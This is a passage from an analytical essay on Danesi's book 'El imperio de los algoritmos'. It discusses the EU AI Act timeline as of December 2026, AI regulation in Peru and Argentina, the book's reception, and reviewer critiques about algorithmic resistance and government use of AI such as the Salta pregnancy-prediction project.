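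On diversity, Danesi had also proposed in 2023 that programmers receive compulsory training in human rights and gender equality. The evidence for more diverse teams is mixed. In *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua, Deng and colleagues, 2020), about 400 AI engineers wrote programs to predict people's mathematical ability. Biased training data caused most of the bias, and women and minorities did not write less biased programs than other engineers. But engineers from the same group tended to make similar errors, so averaging predictions across groups gave better results. This supports mixed teams, though better data would help more.

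Neurorights seem to be a new theme, as Sáenz Leandro doesn't mention any in the book. Danesi defines them as protection for the privacy of thoughts and for "cognitive identity" against technological manipulation. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete brain data its headset had recorded from a former senator, Guido Girardi. Danesi argues that the existence of such rights proves that the law must evolve. This argument is weak, because people can propose a right the law doesn't need, and some jurists think that privacy and freedom of thought already protect the same things. The Chilean case is better evidence for her, although the judges relied on older guarantees as well as the new clause.

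### The AI Act in December 2026

Of the laws in force, the AI Act is the closest to the book's "specific laws". Its nine prohibitions, as listed by the European Commission, are the closest to Danesi's limit on automation. They include social scoring, emotion recognition at work and, since this month, apps that generate nude images of real people without their consent. As in the 2021 draft, software that sorts CVs or scores borrowers is legal but classed as high-risk, so its developers have duties such as data checks and human oversight.

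Most of those duties do not apply yet. In June 2026 the EU adopted amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which delayed the high-risk rules for areas such as hiring and credit by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027. The high-risk rules for AI in regulated products will now apply from 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay is a lack of technical standards, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first finished standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026. Accountants have long had common standards, so Danesi's comparison with financial audits was somewhat premature.

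Enforcement of some transparency duties began on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026), and people must now generally be told when they are talking to a machine. Companies that already had content-generating systems on the market were given until 2 December to mark the output as artificial, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains. Someone rejected by hiring software this month must still rely mainly on data protection and discrimination law.

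Even in 2027, the Act will not bring the independent audits that Danesi wants. The developer of a hiring system will assess it internally and declare that it complies, and outside certification will apply mainly to some biometric systems and regulated products. Public authorities will be able to demand documents, training data and, under stricter conditions, source code. That is more access than a hired auditor usually gets, but officials will probably use it mostly after a complaint.

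Other critics consider the Act too heavy already. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that its requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the Omnibus only postponed the problem. The burden is greatest for small firms, because much of the cost is fixed. A study for the Commission by Renda, Arroyo, Fanni and colleagues (2021) estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay between 193,000 and 330,000 euros to set one up. A cost of 250,000 euros is 10% of a year's revenue for a firm that earns 2.5 million, and 0.01% for one that earns 2.5 billion. ALFIE, a European research project, notes in *EU AI Act implementation* that the Omnibus simplifies some duties for smaller organisations.

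Danesi's general reply is that the contract should steer innovation towards the common good without slowing it. In 2023 she called the open letters in favour of a slowdown "ridiculous". She also defended sorting systems by risk, which spares most software, and warned against "utopian and bureaucratic mandates". Casanovas (2025), in *Sobre la falsa elección entre la regulación y la innovación*, likewise rejects the choice between regulation and innovation. This leaves open how a company with ten employees would pay for an audit. A levy on the industry could help, with a regulator assigning the auditors. Small firms would then pay less, and no company could pick its own auditor.

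### Ibero-America since the appendix

Danesi's appendix, which Sáenz Leandro recommended for comparing countries, is now useful mainly as a record of Ibero-American laws and debates in 2022. At the time, most governments in the region had strategies, principles or bills rather than general AI laws. Spain and Portugal have since come under the AI Act, and several Latin American countries have taken different approaches.

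Peru went furthest towards the European model. Its Congress passed Law 31814 in 2023 to promote AI for economic and social development, with only brief principles on risk, privacy and transparency. The government added detailed rules in a regulation of September 2025, which took effect in early 2026 and phases in its duties by sector. The regulation prohibits some uses and treats others, including hiring and credit assessment, as high-risk. Organisations that use high-risk systems must inform people and provide human supervision. These rules cover much of Danesi's 2022 programme, but they are too recent for anyone to know how well they work.

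Argentina has taken longer, and had passed no general AI law by the end of 2025. Legislators have introduced many bills. One of these, the *Marco legal para la regulación del desarrollo y uso* (2023) in the Chamber of Deputies, was meant to protect human rights and privacy while encouraging innovation. Regulation was still under discussion in October 2026, when Menghini (2026), in *No hay evidencia*, asked Alexander Ditzend, president of the Argentine Society of Artificial Intelligence, how to approach it.

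Argentina has had a rule on human control since 2000. Its data protection law bars courts and public authorities from basing an assessment of a person's conduct solely on an automated profile, and any decision that breaks this rule is void. The rule does not cover private employers, banks or platforms, which make most of the "invisible" decisions that worry Danesi.

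## How the book was received in Argentina and Spain

Little was written about *El imperio de los algoritmos* in Argentina or Spain. It came out in October 2022 with two endorsements, Danesi gave several interviews about AI in 2023, and an independent review appeared in December 2024.

### The endorsements

Galerna promoted the e-book edition with statements by Gabriela Ramos, then UNESCO's assistant director-general for social and human sciences, and Melina Masnatta, then global director of learning and diversity at Globant. Ramos wrote that the field needs more women as authors and analysts, especially ones who start from ethics and human rights, and she welcomed the book as consistent with UNESCO's work. She also highlighted its call for AI literacy, so that people understand how algorithms affect their daily lives. Masnatta called the book necessary because Danesi was a woman in technology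 with legal knowledge, writing at a time when companies adopting AI for the first time were running into problems of bias.

Both statements are promotional. Neither woman examines or disputes any of the book's arguments, or mentions the P.E.A. formula, audits or the appendix. Ramos and Masnatta also worked for organisations with ties to Danesi. According to her guest biography for Teaching Python, Danesi belongs to Women4Ethical AI, a platform that UNESCO created, and Globant profiled her in 2022 in the "Techfluencer" category of its women's awards. Publishers routinely ask sympathetic experts for praise, so this is not improper, but such praise is poor evidence of the book's quality.

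Masnatta makes one substantive point in her statement. She warns of biases that hardly anyone is thinking about yet, and mentions cultural differences and neurodiversity. For example, interview software that scores facial expressions could mark down an autistic applicant who avoids eye contact, and a company that compares only men's results with women's would not notice. She does not say whether Danesi deals with such cases.

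### Press coverage and interviews

There is no known review of the book, or interview about it, from *La Nación*, *Clarín*, *Infobae*, *Perfil*, *Página/12* or the news agency Télam. This is weak evidence that they ignored it, since old newspaper pages can be hard to find and the Argentine government took Télam's website offline in 2024. Still, there is no basis for calling the book widely covered. It is also unclear whether *El País*, the Salamanca newspapers or Spanish radio discussed it.

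SDGs Universities' *Fredi Vivas & the Fascination with Understanding How Machines “Think”*, an Argentine interview from 2023, records a public conversation with Vivas, who runs a data company. The interviewer mentions Danesi's book only to say that Galerna published it, as well as Vivas's earlier introduction to AI. The interview does not discuss her claims.

The conversation still suggests what Argentines were reading about AI at the time. It opens with the remark that ChatGPT, a few months after its release, was still the unavoidable topic. Vivas tried to widen the discussion by pointing out that software robots already handled money transfers, film recommendations and driving routes, which is close to what Danesi calls invisible AI. He also wanted compulsory AI training for legislators and the general public, because the American politicians who questioned Mark Zuckerberg over Cambridge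 Analytica had not seemed to understand their own questions. An interviewer with Danesi's book in mind could have asked whether training is enough when people cannot see the decisions being made.

Danesi's 2023 interviews record her own views rather than a reader's response to the book. Silicon Republic asked her about AI more broadly, and she discussed bias, opaque systems and regulation. She repeated the image in the book's title in a conversation for a training programme run by Huawei, one of the world's largest technology companies, where she was unlikely to face hostile questions.

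Danesi was a guest on Teaching Python, a podcast for schoolteachers, in the episode "Ethics of Artificial Intelligence" of 16 December 2023. For just over half an hour, she and the hosts, Sean and Kelly, discussed the role of AI in society and how to teach the next generation to use it responsibly. The topic fits one of the book's aims, AI literacy, but the episode summary mentions the book only in the guest biography, under an English title.

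Danesi now teaches in Salamanca, where she co-directs a master's programme at the Universidad Pontificia de Salamanca (UPSA). The news site Salamanca24horas posted UPSA's leaflet for the programme's summer school in May 2024, *Gobernanza Ética de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2024). The leaflet shows some local interest in her teaching, but not necessarily in the book.

### The review of December 2024

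Sáenz Leandro, then a doctoral researcher at the Internet Interdisciplinary Institute of the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya, wrote the only independent review found so far. The three-page piece appeared in *Revista CIDOB d'Afers Internacionals*, the journal of the Barcelona Centre for International Affairs. Although it was published in Spain, its concerns are Latin American.

His judgement is favourable. He praises the friendly style and says Danesi goes beyond law and computing to address the ethical and social debates around machine learning. He thinks the best parts are the P.E.A. formula, which he finds intuitive and useful for teaching, and her insistence on explainability and transparency. He adds that her knowledge of regulation enriches the human rights approach.

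Sáenz Leandro praises P.E.A. as a teaching device but doesn't test whether every case of bias fits into it, which is its weakest point. He also recommends the appendix to readers interested in what the region is "currently" discussing, without warning them that by December 2024 it was two years old and already out of date on Peru, Spain and Portugal.

He raises two reservations, writing that Danesi "leaves paths open" for further work on how people resist these technologies and on what Latin American governments do with them. He calls neither a mistake, and he concludes that the book does its job by urging readers to ask who is in control and how they exercise that power. Both points belong to his own research agenda, which he calls "impensar" (unthinking) AI from Latin America. It involves looking for alternative ways to understand how people make technology their own, and doing more field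 research on how automation affects public goods and human rights in the region.

### How people resist and adapt algorithms

The first point concerns users. Sáenz Leandro refers to Tiziano Bonini and Emiliano Treré's work on "algorithmic resistance", the ways people work around or against the software that manages them. In *Algorithms of Resistance* (2024), they look at gig workers, among others, who share what they have learnt about an app and act on it together.

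This can work on delivery apps. Suppose an app offers a courier two dollars for an order and adds fifty cents each time someone declines. If four couriers in a row decline, the fifth is offered four dollars. Couriers can discover this pattern without seeing the code by comparing offers in a chat group. But they need to hold out together, because the offer stops rising once someone accepts. Holding out can also lose them income if the app gives fewer orders to couriers who decline.

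Latin American couriers had also protested openly before Danesi's book appeared. In July 2020, Brazilian delivery workers went on strike for better pay and an end to arbitrary suspensions from the apps. They also demanded that the Colombian company Rappi scrap the points system it used to decide who could work where.

Sáenz Leandro's other example is "mutual domestication", a term he takes from Ignacio Siles and Edgar Gómez-Cruz. Media researchers had long used "domestication" for the way households fit a new device, such as a television, into their routines. In 2019, Siles and his co-authors applied the idea to Costa Rican Netflix users and added that the process works in both directions. Viewers fit the recommendations into their evenings and sometimes ignore or deliberately influence them, while Netflix uses records of what they watch to shape what they see next.

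This research complicates Danesi's picture of algorithms that make decisions unnoticed, since a courier who has worked out how refusing one offer affects the next knows a good deal about an "invisible" system. It is also relevant to the third letter of P.E.A., if "learning" means what software picks up in use, because some of the people the software learns from are trying to influence what it learns.

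The point would be rather harsh as a complaint about an introductory book. Danesi had 278 pages to cover everything from the definition of an algorithm to the laws of Ibero-America, and *Algorithms of Resistance* came out after her book. But the Netflix study was available, and a few pages on couriers would have shown what workers themselves can do, which a reader who drives for an app might reasonably want to know. The remedies in Sáenz Leandro's summary, such as audits, ethical design and new laws, are mostly tasks for specialists and legislators.

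Resistance also has limits, which supports Danesi's emphasis on law. A company can change its scoring overnight or remove troublesome workers from the app. Spain's 2021 "rider law" helps by requiring companies to tell workers' representatives the parameters and rules of algorithms that affect working conditions. With that information, workers can bargain over the rules without having to guess what they are.

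Danesi hardly addresses the question in her later work. In her 2025 *Telos* article, she writes about citizens mainly as people who still have to learn about AI, and she does not discuss those who already understand an algorithm well enough to challenge it.

### Governments between companies and citizens

Second, Sáenz Leandro asks how governments eager to modernise can end up extending technology companies' power and surveillance at the expense of citizens' rights. He connects this with the Argentine political scientist Óscar Oszlak's work on the "exponential state", which concerns governments facing rapid technological change.

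He also cites Paola Ricaurte, Siles and Gómez-Cruz on "algorithmic governmentality". "Governmentality" is Michel Foucault's term for governing people by shaping the conditions in which they act, as well as by giving orders. The three researchers study how such power works through algorithms in Latin America, where officials often adopt Silicon Valley's ideas about the future along with its products. They see the region's dependence on foreign technology as neocolonial.

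A project in the Argentine province of Salta illustrates the problem. In 2018 the provincial government was working with Microsoft on a system to predict which girls would become pregnant as teenagers, using data from poor neighbourhoods. The governor, Juan Manuel Urtubey, said on television that the technology could identify, years ahead, a girl with an 86% likelihood of pregnancy. Researchers at a UBA laboratory for applied AI then found that the test data included near-copies of records from the training data. A program can score well on such a test by matching these records to the ones it was trained on, so the test could not show how well the system would make predictions about new girls.

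Microsoft's power and a lack of regulation, two of the causes Danesi stresses, explain only part of this case. The province supplied the data, chose whom to study and advertised the results. Similarly, in the dispute over facial recognition in Buenos Aires, city officials made the excessive requests for biometric data. If governments themselves buy and promote AI, a new law will not be enough unless somebody independent can enforce it against them.

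The second point is therefore the stronger one, and it is fair even for an introductory book, because it affects whether the proposed remedies would work and is easy to explain to a beginner. Sáenz Leandro reports that Danesi uses cases from several Latin American administrations, so she had material for raising it. His wording suggests that she could have gone further, but he does not accuse her of ignoring governments.

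Her later proposals partly answer it. The mandatory audits and public transparency about AI in institutions that she demanded in 2025 would apply to a project like Salta's. The treaty and the "Tech Ambassador" that she and Torres Jarrín proposed in 2024 are less useful here because they treat governments as a counterweight to the companies, so they would do little about a governor who wants what a company is selling.

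Danesi's current teaching goes a little further and includes the design, operation and review of agencies that supervise AI, according to *Derechos digitales y auditorías algorítmicas*, UPSA's guide to her 2026–27 course. An agency independent of the ministry buying the software would address much of Sáenz Leandro's concern, but the list of topics doesn't show whether Danesi argues for one.

A compulsory course on the same master's programme covers the dependence he describes in more detail. It is taught by Masnatta, who endorsed the book in 2022. Her guide, UPSA's *Big Tech Companies y derechos humanos*, covers control over chips and data centres, poorer countries' dependence on foreign algorithms, and "ethics washing", which means using ethical language to improve a company's image without changing its practices. It also covers whether Latin America's position is an opportunity or a trap,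 given that the most advanced models cost as much there as in Silicon Valley while skilled workers earn about a quarter of international rates. An annual subscription of 240 dollars is about 0.2% of a 100,000-dollar salary but almost 1% of a 25,000-dollar one.

Ricaurte's own criticism goes deeper than these courses seem to. In remarks reported by Tec de Monterrey, a Mexican university, she describes the whole life cycle of AI as "extractivism", from mining minerals to collecting data. Danesi thinks better design can reduce the environmental harm. Ricaurte would also ask whose land and data the industry takes, and making models more efficient does not settle that question. Both women agree that regulation is needed, but Ricaurte also argues for community projects.

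### The book as course reading

*El imperio de los algoritmos* is still in use at UPSA in Salamanca, where it is one of eight readings for Danesi's course running from September 2026 to January 2027. The others include legal works on neurorights and a treatise on AI edited by Corvalán. A popular introduction is a slightly surprising choice for a postgraduate course, but some students may have no legal or technical training. Danesi chose the reading for her own students, so the listing doesn't show whether the book has influenced other scholars. Masnatta's much longer reading list does not include the book.

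The connection with UNESCO has lasted too. Dafna Feinholz, a UNESCO director and co-chair of Women4Ethical AI, was on the opening programme of the master's summer school in June 2026, according to UPSA's *Gobernanza Ética de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026). Citations by academics with no link to Danesi would be better evidence of the book's influence than the reading list or the summer school, but it is unclear how many there are.
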